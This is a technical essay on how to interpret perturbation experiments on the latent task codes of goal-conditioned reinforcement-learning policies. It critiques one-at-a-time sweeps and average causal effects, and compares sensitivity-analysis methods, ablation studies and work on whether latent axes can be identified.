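The sweep in the path plots may have been too narrow to disrupt a skill that all four tasks share. The reward sweep, from −4 to 4, would probably have disrupted such a skill and lowered the reward, so the flat curve for z₂ favours the simpler explanation that the policy ignores z₂. This inference holds only if the policy earned some reward at z₂'s ordinary value. If μ was a mixture of all the tasks' codes and the policy was already failing there, changing z₂ had no working skill to disrupt.

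The reward curves for z₃ and z₄ look much the same, even though the two features shifted the turning point in opposite directions in the path plots. Reward can miss such differences because many behaviours earn the same amount. Under the reward for Top, for example, runs that end at Left and runs that end at Right are equally bad. A feature that sends the point left would have the same curve as one that sends it right, so an experimenter could learn how much each feature matters for reaching Top but not what it does.

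Scoring the same run under all four rewards would recover some of this information about direction, because a run that earns nothing for Top, Bottom or Left and a lot for Right must have gone to Right. The paper plots each goal's reward separately but doesn't define μ. If μ is the mean over all tasks, the four plots describe the same codes, and a value of z₁ that raises the curves for Top and Left together would confirm the diagonal split seen in the paths. If each plot uses its own task's mean, the runs differ from plot to plot, and the curves can't be compared to infer direction.

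*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a related warning about *integrated gradients*, a measure that averages the small effects of an input along the line from a baseline input to the real one. It also leaves out part of the causal structure that an analyst may want to know.

### Results for the corridor

The corridor curves overlapped considerably, and those for Top and Bottom were noisier than those for Right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the point has to turn away from its initial path after leaving the corridor to reach the top or bottom goal, but not the right one. That is plausible, since a small change in the code could decide whether the point turns. But too few rollouts per value would also make a curve look noisy. The effects for Top are small, with a scale of only −15 to 15, so random variation would be more visible there than for Right, whose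 scale is −40 to 30. Chattopadhyay and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the measured expectations and computed its uncertainty at each value. Doing the same here would help separate real bends in the curve from noise.

For the corridor, Kumar and colleagues also report a *normalised importance*, which expresses each feature's effect on a task as one number from 0 to 1. Normalising makes features easy to compare within a task but removes the absolute size of their effects. For example, if four features have average effects of size 20, 10, 10 and 0, dividing each by their total gives importances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Effects of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 give the same importances, although they might be only noise. Dividing by the largest effect has the same drawback. Normalising also removes the sign and shape of the curve, so a steady rise and a single sharp drop can receive the same score.

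The corridor importances also combine five training runs with different random seeds, which is harder to defend because z₁ can have a different role in each run. If four policies each relied entirely on a different feature, the average importance of every feature would be 0.25. A reader would conclude that each policy relies equally on all four features, which is false for every policy. Reporting each seed separately or matching features by their effects before averaging would avoid this problem.

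The text calls z₁ essential in the corridor, but the caption of the path plots reports no significant effect. The most likely explanation is still that the passage was copied from the four-goal task, but both statements could be true. The importances come from five policies and the paths presumably from one, so z₁ may matter in some of the other four. Or, if μ mixes several tasks, z₁ may affect the reward around that mixed code but have little effect around Top's code. The paper tests neither possibility. The claim that z₁ is essential in the corridor therefore has little support, and the identical sentences there about z₂, z₃ and z₄ are no more reliable unless the curves support them.

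### Results for five robot-arm tasks

The largest experiment used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Kumar and colleagues selected five tasks that involve pushing (Push, Window Open, Window Close, Drawer Open and Drawer Close), which they called *MT5*. Their ATE-PPO policy had an average success rate of 0.41 (spread 0.08), roughly double the TE-PPO baseline's 0.20 (spread 0.01). The 21% gain they report is a difference in percentage points.

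Even the better policy failed more often than it succeeded. A policy that always solved two of the five tasks and never the other three would score 0.40, and one that always solved only one would score 0.20. The averages are about what one would expect if each policy had learned some tasks and not others, though they don't prove it.

The ACE curves for MT5 were again noisy and overlapping, and the effects were near zero for Push and Drawer Open. The features may still influence the arm in those tasks. If the policy fails at every setting of a feature, the reward stays low and the curve is flat, even if one setting moves the arm left and another moves it right. The curve is also flat if the policy solves the task at every setting. The success rate for each task would distinguish the two cases.

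Some indirect evidence suggests that the policy had not learned Push, the task of pushing an object to a target. Kumar and colleagues trained the same policy for ten more epochs on each of four new tasks. Its average return was 2.69 on Push Wall, where the arm has to push the object around a wall, and 0.89 on Push Back, where it pushes the object the other way, compared with 80.91 on Coffee Button and 584.29 on Faucet Open. Reward scales may differ between tasks, so the low returns are only a hint.

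A zero effect is more informative when the system performs its task well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences by their first three entries, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. The ACE of the third entry was zero. When they replaced each entry in turn with random noise across a million test sequences, 1,956 predictions changed for the first entry, 9 for the second and none for the third, so the network did ignore the third entry. On Push, by contrast, the reward curve would be flat whether the policy ignored a feature or used it to fail in a different way.

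The text on MT5 also contradicts itself. One sentence describes z₂ as an auxiliary variable with an effect close to zero, but the next describes z₂ and z₃ as significant for opening tasks and z₁ as significant for closing tasks. The first sentence is probably left over from another passage, because it appears word for word in the passages on the four goals and the corridor, while the second fits only MT5.

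MT5 has two opening tasks, but the effects on Drawer Open were near zero. Only in Window Open, then, could z₂ and z₃ have had a sizeable effect on opening, and one task can't show that they have anything to do with opening in general. If the analyst divided each task's importance scores by their total, the scores for Drawer Open would add up to as much as those for any other task, which may have hidden how small the effects on that task were.

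The claim that z₁ is related to closing has better support because neither closing task was among those with near-zero effects. But Window Close and Drawer Close may be the tasks the policy learned best, in which case z₁ could matter for any task the policy can do. For instance, z₁ might control how far the arm reaches instead of something specific to closing, and we can't distinguish the two from reward alone.

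The ACE could be more informative if it were computed on more detailed outcomes than reward. In the digit experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues computed the effect of each latent feature on every pixel. In the resulting images, one feature seemed to rotate the digit 8 and another to change its size. For the robot arm, an experimenter could compute the ACE on the positions of the drawer and window and on the final position of the gripper. A feature that controls closing should move both the drawer and the window towards their closed positions, even in runs that earn little reward.

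## Theory: what changing one feature at a time leaves untested

The path plots and the ACE curves both come from experiments in which Kumar and colleagues held three numbers of a task code fixed and varied the fourth. Statisticians call this a *one-at-a-time design*. It is a familiar subject in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a model contributes to the variation in its output. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual version, in which the analyst sets every input to its normal value, moves one input to its minimum and maximum, puts it back, and goes on to the next.

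Changing one input at a time is popular because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from that input. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli estimated that 96 of every 100 sensitivity analyses published in 2014 never changed inputs together. He gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only under a particular combination of conditions, which an analyst who changes the conditions separately will never find.

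### How much of the input space the design reaches

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against the design. Rescale every input so that its range has length 1. With k inputs, the possible combinations then fill a k-dimensional cube, and the baseline is at its centre. Changing one input moves the tested point at most ½ from the centre, which takes it to the middle of a face but never to a corner. All the tested points therefore lie inside the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

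π^(k/2) / (2ᵏ Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which for even k makes the last factor equal to the factorial of k/2. For four features, the share is π² / (16 · 2), or about 0.31.

| Number of features, k | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |

For a code of 64 numbers, the share is about 1.7 × 10⁻³⁹. These figures overstate the coverage, because the tested points lie only on k straight lines through the centre, which Saltelli and colleagues call a "hypercross". A perturbation experiment also tests only k lines, but they cross at the code for a task such as Top, which need not be near the centre of the range.

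The volume argument identifies a region where the experimenter has no data, and whether that matters depends on what the policy does there. The volumes don't measure how wrong the conclusions are, since any finite set of points has zero volume, even a thousand codes scattered at random through the cube.

### When the untested region matters

Suppose that the readout is a sum of separate effects, one per feature:

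f(z) = c + g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + ... + gₖ(zₖ).

If the features' effects add, the one-at-a-time results are enough to predict every untested corner of the cube. The experimenter takes the readout at the baseline and adds the change that each moved feature produced by itself. For example, if moving z₁ raises the reward by 10 and moving z₂ raises it by 5, moving both raises it by 15.

Saltelli and colleagues accept the design only for models that an analyst has shown to be linear. Linearity is the right condition when the analyst tries only the two ends of each range, since the function could bend in between. A sweep over many values would show the bend, so a dense sweep requires only that the effects be additive, and the g's can have any shape.

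The design fails when features *interact*, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. If z₄ "overwrites" z₃ in the corridor, as claimed, then those two features interact. Neural networks produce interactions easily. In a tanh unit, for example, raising one feature's contribution by 0.4 has about 140 times as much effect when the other inputs add up to 0 as when they add up to 3.

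Whether two features interact also depends on the readout. In the diagonal-push account of the four-goal policy, z₁ and z₃ each add a push to the point's first move, so their effects on that move do not interact. Their effects on the reward for Top do interact, because the point reaches Top only when both pushes are correct. Rotating the code's axes can also create or remove an interaction.

### Redundancy and joint necessity

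Two small tables show how badly changing one feature at a time can mislead. Suppose each of two features is off or on, and the readout is 1 if the policy succeeds and 0 if it fails. One policy succeeds when at least one feature is on, and the other succeeds only when both are.

| z₁ | z₂ | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 |
| off | on | 1 | 0 |
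| on | on | 1 | 1 |

The policy for which either feature is enough shows *redundancy*. If both features start on, turning off z₁ or z₂ alone changes nothing because the other is still on. The experimenter concludes that the policy uses neither feature, although it fails when both are off.

When the policy that needs both features starts with both off, turning on either one alone changes nothing. Both again look useless, although together they determine the outcome. Something similar happens in the four-goal scheme if an experimenter starts from Bottom's code and records only the reward for Top. Changing z₁ sends the point to Left and changing z₃ sends it to Right, so neither change earns any reward for Top, although changing both would send the point there.

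Which mistake is possible depends on the baseline. When both features start off, turning on either one makes the redundant policy succeed. The policy that needs both features fails if either is turned off from a baseline with both on. A finding of no effect or a large effect is therefore evidence only about the baseline tested.

A *two-by-two design* solves the problem by running all four combinations, which is one more than the baseline and the two single changes. The experimenter then computes

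I = f(on, on) − f(on, off) − f(off, on) + f(off, off).

If the effects add up, I is 0. Its sign distinguishes the other two cases. For the redundant policy, I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second feature has no further effect once the first is on. For the policy that needs both features, I is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

A non-zero I can come from the scale of the readout. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4, then I is 1, but each feature doubles the reward, and taking logarithms removes the interaction. The interactions in both columns of the table remain on any scale that keeps different outcomes different, because in each column a feature has an effect at only one setting of the other feature.

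Sweeping a continuous feature over a wider range may not help either. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy network that computes f = a + b − ab. For inputs of 0 and 1, this reproduces the column where either feature is enough. The slope of f with respect to a is 1 − b, so when b is 1, changing a by any amount leaves the output unchanged. The paper also shows how an active input can have no net effect in this network, because its direct effect on the output cancels its effect through a hidden unit. So even the wide, flat reward curve for z₂ in the four-goal task doesn't rule out a second feature that does the same job.

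### The cost of testing combinations

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of feature values, so it would reveal every interaction on the chosen grid of values. If the experimenter tries five values of each feature, including the baseline, a code of k numbers needs 1 + 4k runs in a one-at-a-time design and 5ᵏ in a full factorial design. For a code of four numbers, that is 17 runs versus 625. For the 64-number code that Sakib and colleagues used in their maze, it is 257 versus about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

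A run here means one tested code. Because the policy draws its actions at random, each code may need twenty rollouts or more, so the full design for four features might take 12,500 rollouts. A computer can simulate that many rollouts quickly for a point in a plane, so the four-goal experiment could easily have included every combination.

For longer codes, the experimenter could test all pairs of features but no larger groups. With five values per feature, this takes 113 runs for four features and 32,513 for 64. It finds any interaction between two features at the chosen baseline, but it can miss redundancy among three. If any one of three features is enough for success, removing one or two does no harm, and only removing all three shows that they matter.

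### Morris, Sobol and Shapley

Several methods get some information about combinations without testing them all. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed repeating the one-at-a-time design from randomly chosen starting points. The basic quantity is the *elementary effect* of feature i:

EEᵢ(z) = [f(z with zᵢ raised by Δ) − f(z)] / Δ.

The experimenter picks a random code, changes one feature, keeps that change, changes the next feature, and continues until each has changed once. With k features, this takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each feature. The experimenter repeats this from N starting points, for a total of N(k + 1) runs. With ten starting points, that is 50 runs for four features and 650 for 64.

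The mean of a feature's elementary effects measures its overall influence. Their standard deviation, as pyDOE3's *Sampling Designs* explains, indicates curvature or interactions. For either policy in the truth table, turning on z₁ has an effect of 1 at one setting of z₂ and 0 at the other. If both settings are equally common, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Neither feature looks useless any longer, but the two policies get identical scores, so the method detects an interaction without showing whether it is redundancy or joint necessity.

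Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the mean. If z₁ helps when z₂ is off and does equal harm when z₂ is on, its mean effect is zero, so analysts also average the absolute values of the effects. mogp-emulator's *Procedure* lists this statistic as μ*.

*Sobol indices* divide up the variance of the readout. The experimenter samples codes at random and asks how much of the resulting variation comes from each feature. The *first-order index* is

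Sᵢ = Var(E[f | zᵢ]) / Var(f),

the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if zᵢ were fixed. The *total index* is

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except zᵢ)] / Var(f),

the share that remains, on average, when everything except zᵢ is fixed. It includes every interaction in which zᵢ takes part, so the gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ measures those interactions.

Suppose each feature in the truth table is on half the time, independently of the other. When either feature is enough, the policy succeeds three times in four, so the variance of success is 3/16. Average success is 1 with z₁ on and 1/2 with z₁ off. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a first-order index of 1/3 for z₁. With z₂ fixed, the variance left is 0 if z₂ is on, because z₁ then makes no difference, and 1/4 if z₂ is off, because z₁ then determines the outcome. The average of these is 1/8,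 and dividing it by 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3. The policy that needs both features has the same two indices.

To estimate a total index, the experimenter draws a random code, replaces only zᵢ with a newly drawn value, and compares the two results. The formula in *Saltelli Algorithm* averages half the squared difference over many pairs. This method also changes one feature at a time, but from a different baseline each time, which lets it detect interactions. The usual scheme for estimating both indices takes M(k + 2) runs, where M is the number of random codes. With M = 1,000, it takes 6,000 runs for four features and 66,000 for 64.

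When paired rollouts use different random numbers, a feature that the policy ignores will get a positive total index, because squaring the differences makes random variation count as influence. Using the same random numbers and starting state makes the two rollouts identical for such a feature, so its index is correctly zero.

Every pair, triple and larger group of features also has an index, which makes 2ᵏ − 1 indices including those for single features. Computing them all is infeasible for large k, so *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) recommends the first-order and total indices as a workable summary. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) explains that both are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated. This is a problem for task codes, because four tasks give only four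 clusters of codes, and the features in such a small set are bound to be correlated. An experimenter can vary the features independently, but most of the resulting codes won't resemble any real one.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. When features are switched on one at a time in a random order, each gets credit for the change it causes, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all k! orders. The values add up to the difference between having all features on and having all of them off. For variance, Iooss and others use a version called the *Shapley effect*, which divides contributions from interaction or correlation among the features involved.

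Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit in the policy for which either is enough, and whichever comes last gets it all in the policy that needs both. Each feature therefore has a value of 1/2 in both policies. Like the other two methods, this one shows that both features matter but not how they combine, so the experimenter still has to look at the four outcomes to find that out.

To apply Shapley values to a task code, the experimenter must define "off", since a coordinate always has some value. One sensible choice is to let "on" mean Top's value and "off" mean Bottom's. The Shapley values then divide the difference between the two behaviours among the features. Four features give only 16 mixtures of the two codes, so the experimenter can run them all. One of these mixtures copies only z₁ and z₃ from Bottom, and running it would test the scheme for the four goals.

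The exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as the number of inputs, k, grows. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) reduced the number of times a block of samples must be evaluated from k! · k to 2ᵏ. For ten inputs, this reduces the number from about 36 million to 1,024, but for 64 inputs it is still about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Similarly, according to Liu and colleagues, fully describing the effect of one path among k in a network requires measuring it in 2ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, one for each way of altering the other paths. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders.

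| Method | What it measures | Runs, 4 features | Runs, 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five values | Effects at one baseline | 17 | 257 |
| All pairs, five values | Effects and two-way interactions at one baseline | 113 | 32,513 |
| Full factorial, five values | All effects and interactions on the grid | 625 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Morris, ten starting points | Average effect and how much it varies | 50 | 650 |
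| Sobol, 1,000 random codes | Shares of variance, with and without interactions | 6,000 | 66,000 |
| Shapley, exact, two values | Share of the difference between two codes | 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Shapley, 1,000 random orders | Estimate of the same share | 16 are enough | about 63,000 |

For a short code, a full factorial or a complete set of mixtures takes little computation, so the summaries aren't very useful. For a long code, Morris's method takes less than three times as much computation as a single one-at-a-time sweep and gives at least some indication of interactions.

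### Two tests on systems that play video games

Researchers have tried single changes on two systems where they could check the conclusions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers know exactly. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The simulation contained 3,510 transistors and could run three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

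The change had no effect on any game for 1,565 of the transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the counts is off by one.) An experimenter who knew nothing about the chip could easily describe some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding binary digits, that happen to matter for one game's start-up and not another's.

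Some of the 1,565 harmless transistors may have had backups, but Jonas and Kording didn't disable any in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether they did. The result mainly shows how a label can mislead. "Stops Donkey Kong but not the other two" accurately described what happened but poorly described what the transistor does, partly because there were only three games and the readout was so coarse. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A feature that seems to control Bottom in a test with three tasks could be mislabeled in the same way, though the risk is smaller because training rewards a task code for separating the tasks, whereas the chip's designers didn't arrange its transistors by game.

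Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, directly compared single changes with combinations of changes. They evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play Space Invaders. Its input was two successive screens, each compressed to six numbers. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

They first disabled every neuron and every connection separately, with 512 trials of 16 games for each. Then they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 different combinations of disabled parts. The two methods gave different results for neuron 0, which selects the "no action" move. Disabling it alone had little effect, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. In the single tests, the most harmful connection to remove was the one from neuron 0 to itself, yet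 removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no damage.

This happens because of a second connection, through which input neuron −4 excites neuron 0. Neuron 0's connection to itself suppresses that excitation. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active, and the network keeps selecting the do-nothing action. If the connection from neuron −4 is also removed, neuron 0 no longer receives the excitation that the self-connection was needed to suppress.

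| | Self-connection present | Self-connection removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Excitation from −4 present** | Plays normally | Mostly does nothing |
| **Excitation from −4 removed** | Plays normally | Plays normally |

Removing only the excitation has no effect, so changing one feature at a time would not reveal that the excitation is why the self-connection matters. Neuroscientists have found similar cases in animals, where a second injury can restore an ability lost to the first.

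Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single changes gave biased results. Their case is convincing for explaining the network, because the mechanism is a pair of connections that only a combined change reveals. But the single tests correctly answered a narrower question, since removing neuron 0 alone from the working network does change very little. The Shapley value is also correct, but it answers a different question. It averages over thousands of networks with many other parts missing, and nobody would ever use most of those networks.

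The study covers only one network, which played poorly. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that its arrangement was wasteful, because evolution had added a connection to suppress a harmful input when it could have removed the input. A network trained by gradient descent may contain fewer such arrangements or different ones. But if an interaction like this can appear among 51 connections, a policy with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units is large enough to contain one.

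The combined tests took only about twice as many games as the single tests. The single tests took 70 × 512 × 16 games, or about 573,000, and the combined tests took 70,000 × 16, or about 1.1 million. The single tests needed so many because Fakhar and Hilgetag repeated each one thousands of times to average out chance. An experimenter who has to repeat rollouts anyway can vary the other features between repeats and learn something about interactions with little extra computation.

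*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the sampled Shapley method to a much larger system, Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 processing blocks called experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by only 14%, while removing one of the most important experts did about as much harm. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, but it could equally mean that many of the 70 do work that maths problems don't require, such as identifying languages. Strictly, a group of experts is redundant only if the model can lose each of them separately but not all of them together. In the first layer, removing seven of the eight experts at once caused no significant drop in performance on the study's own tasks. So those seven weren't simply compensating for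 one another, although the remaining expert could have been compensating for them all.

### Unfamiliar codes

Saltelli and colleagues note that analysts dislike changing many inputs at once partly because the model becomes more likely to crash or misbehave. They count this as an advantage, because a crash often exposes an error in the program. In a trained policy, strange behaviour more often means that the latent code is unlike any the policy received in training.

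By the end of training on four tasks, a policy receives codes from four small clouds, one for each task. The encoder's standard deviation is at most 0.2, so nearly all of a task's codes fit in a four-dimensional box with sides of 1.2. The ACE plots range from −4 to 4, which for four features gives a four-dimensional cube with sides of 8. The four boxes together fill at most 4 × (1.2/8)⁴ of this cube, or about 0.2%. The policy has trained on somewhat more than this because the clouds moved while the encoder was learning, but it is very unlikely to have trained on most of the cube.

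This weakens the volume argument. When modeling a river or a chemical reaction, any combination of inputs in the cube may occur, so a model that is wrong in the corners is a bad one. But most task codes in the cube will never occur unless an experimenter sets them, so the policy doesn't use the corners that a one-at-a-time sweep leaves untested.

It also counts against the remedies. If an experimenter draws codes evenly from the whole cube to compute Sobol indices, at least 99.8% will fall outside the four boxes. The indices will measure quite accurately how the network extrapolates, but very little of how it performs its four tasks. A single sweep from Top's code has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it can pass through another task's box only if that task's other three features are close to Top's.

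Sometimes the experimenter wants to study extrapolation. If a robot will receive new codes after training, its behaviour between and beyond the clouds matters a great deal. But a failure at an unfamiliar code is poor evidence of what each feature does in the tasks the policy has learned.

A simple precaution is to report how far each tested code is from the nearest cloud, in standard deviations. For a code z and a task t with mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ, the distance is

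d = √(Σᵢ ((zᵢ − μₜᵢ) / σₜᵢ)²),

and the experimenter takes the smallest value over the tasks. A code that the encoder draws for one of four tasks, with four features, typically has a distance of about 2. Starting from the mean of Top's cloud and moving one feature by 1 gives a distance of at least 5 from Top, so unless another task's cloud is nearby, that code is clearly unfamiliar. The mixtures of Top's and Bottom's codes are a compromise. Each number in them is familiar by itself, although the combination may not be.

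Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, illustrated the difference between familiar and unfamiliar values in its 2026 work on steering networks. Its interactive demonstration uses Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. An encoder turns each image of the car into a vector of 64 numbers, and the vectors for real images lie along a curve that follows the car's position. The demonstration moves the vector from one position to another along the curve, in a straight line, or in the direction that a linear probe associates with position. The displayed images are sharp on the curve and become blurred away from it.

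The program makes each displayed image by blending the 20 real images whose vectors are nearest, so the blur shows that the straight line passes through a region with no real images nearby. It doesn't show what a policy would do there. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* says that when the underlying shape is curved, adding a fixed vector may either have no effect or make the model incoherent. In a perturbation experiment, an experimenter could wrongly conclude from the first result that the feature is unused, or from the second that it is essential.

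The outputs of real models provide better evidence. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved changes in language models and in a model that generates video. The straight changes passed through regions without real activations and produced unnatural outputs. When they searched for changes that would keep the outputs natural, the activations followed the curve. One of their examples is the days of the week, which Goodfire's *manifold steering* explains in plainer terms. The model arranges the days in a cycle, so a straight line between two distant days cuts across the middle, where there is no day.

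Task codes could easily have a similar shape. Suppose a policy has trained on goals all the way round a circle, and the code for a goal in direction θ is (cos θ, sin θ). The code for Top is (0, 1), and the code for a goal halfway between Top and Right is about (0.71, 0.71). Moving from one to the other along familiar codes requires changing both numbers together. If the experimenter changes only z₁, the code moves to (0.71, 1), which lies outside the circle and belongs to no goal. Every one-at-a-time sweep therefore leaves the familiar codes almost at once, even though each feature has a clear meaning. With only four training tasks, there is no curve to follow, because nothing in training determines what lies between the clouds. An experimenter who wants to move smoothly from Top to Right and stay on familiar codes has to train the policy on the goals in between.

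## Evidence from policies trained to give each feature a known meaning

Ordinary training shapes the space of codes but often leaves the choice of axes in that space close to arbitrary. So z₁, z₂ and the rest may be the wrong things to vary, even with sensible precautions such as testing combinations of features and staying close to familiar codes. Some researchers therefore choose a meaning for each feature in advance, train the policy to use the features that way, and then perturb them to check whether the training worked.

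### The problem of axes

Rotating the codes in the four-goal example changed what each feature seemed to do but not how the policy behaved. The same is true of any task code. Take a trained encoder and policy, and let R be a rotation of the code space. Now build a second system whose encoder outputs u = Rz instead of z, and whose policy begins by undoing the rotation, so that π′(a | s, u) = π(a | s, R⁻¹u). For every task,

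π′(a | s, Rz) = π(a | s, R⁻¹Rz) = π(a | s, z).

As before, the first layer can undo the rotation, this time by using the weights WR⁻¹ in place of W, so the two systems choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every state and earn the same reward. The same adjustment works for the inference network in TE-PPO. Because a rotation doesn't stretch the space, the inference network gives the rotated code the same probability density as the original, so that part of the training reward doesn't change either.

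A one-at-a-time experiment gives different results for the two systems. Let z₁ move a point to the right and z₂ move it up, so that the code (z₁, z₂) produces a displacement of (z₁, z₂). Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,

and the second policy recovers z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2.

| Change to the code | Original system | Rotated system |
|---|---|---|
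| First feature raised by 1 | 1 right | 0.71 right, 0.71 down |
| Second feature raised by 1 | 1 up | 0.71 right, 0.71 up |

An experimenter would describe the original system as having a left-right feature and an up-down feature, and the rotated system as having two diagonal features.

Whether a feature is idle can also depend on the axes. If the original policy used z₁ and ignored z₂, raising either u₁ or u₂ by 1 in the rotated version would move the point 0.71 to the right, and neither feature would look idle. So when Kumar and colleagues counted active features to judge how many skills their policy had learned, the count depended partly on the axes. The number of independent directions that affect the behavior is the same in both versions, because raising u₁ and lowering u₂ by the same amount in the rotated one still has no effect.

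### What can fix the axes

Anything in training that treats each coordinate separately weakens the symmetry. For example, if an encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to one coordinate and 0.05 to the other, the codes for a task form an ellipse lined up with the axes. The encoder can't produce the same ellipse rotated by 45 degrees, because it draws each coordinate independently. Training can therefore favor certain axes, probably ones that put the larger noise where it does least harm, though these needn't be left-right and up-down. If the standard deviations are equal, the cloud of codes is round and the symmetry returns. This could easily happen in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, because training rewards spread and the standard deviation can't exceed 0.2, so every coordinate might reach that limit.

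Penalties work in a similar way. A penalty on the sum of absolute values is 1 for the code (1, 0) and 1.41 for its rotated version, (0.71, 0.71), so it favours codes that lie along an axis. A penalty on the sum of squares is 1 for both and favours neither.

Some current training methods have the full symmetry. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) trains a policy without any task reward. It draws a code z, called a skill, holds it constant for the whole rollout, and maximises the expected sum of

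(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where φ is a learned map from states to vectors, and s and s′ are consecutive states. The policy earns reward for moving φ in the direction of z. Rotating φ and z together leaves this product unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged the one constraint on φ, which limits how far it can move in a single step. If the codes come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, nothing in the objective favours one set of axes.

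*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a closely related method learns features that match the true features of the environment up to a linear transformation. The proof has several conditions, including that an ideal observer could identify the skill from two consecutive states. This is a strong result about what the features contain as a group, but it is less helpful to someone who perturbs them individually, because a linear transformation allows one coordinate to be, for example, 0.6 times the horizontal position plus 0.8 times the vertical position.

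### Why more data does not solve the problem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee that a network trained on images alone will separate factors such as an object's position, size and colour. Researchers who model images had hoped that networks would do this. For any model with two or more statistically independent latent features, there are infinitely many others that produce exactly the same distribution of images, but in which every feature is a mixture of all the original ones. A learning method that has only the images can't determine which model is the right one.

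The theorem also covers distributions with corners. If two features are each uniform between 0 and 1, their codes fill a square. Rotating the square directly would visibly change the distribution, but the features can still be mixed without changing it. Stretching each coordinate until its distribution is a bell curve turns the square into a round cloud, which can be rotated before the stretching is reversed. The codes then fill the square evenly again, but each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

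The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a method could still succeed if its built-in assumptions suited the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate features. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the separation scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed alone. The experimenters couldn't identify the good runs without labels, because measures such as image reconstruction error didn't reliably track the scores.

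Task labels and rewards give a goal-conditioned policy more to learn from than images alone, but they don't fix the axes, because the rotated system gets the same labels and rewards. The large effect of the seed also suggests that a second training run may mix the features as well as renumber them.

### Goal codes learned from simple comparisons

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, proposed letting an agent's actions determine the axes of its representation. They paired each feature with a small policy and rewarded the pair when the policy changed that feature and no other. In a toy world with a square that could move in four directions, two of the four features came to track the square's vertical position and the other two its horizontal position.

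People can also supply the axes directly. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) did this with easy questions about pairs of camera images, such as which one shows the door open wider. Each answer concerns one factor, and training ties that factor to one coordinate of the code, so a rotated code would no longer fit the answers. The user then marks the factors that matter for the tasks, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position on a table, and the goal code keeps only those coordinates.

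The policy trains on goals sampled uniformly from the full range of each coordinate, and its reward is the negative squared distance between the current image's code and the goal. A sweep within that range therefore uses values the policy has trained on, which avoids much of the problem with unfamiliar codes.

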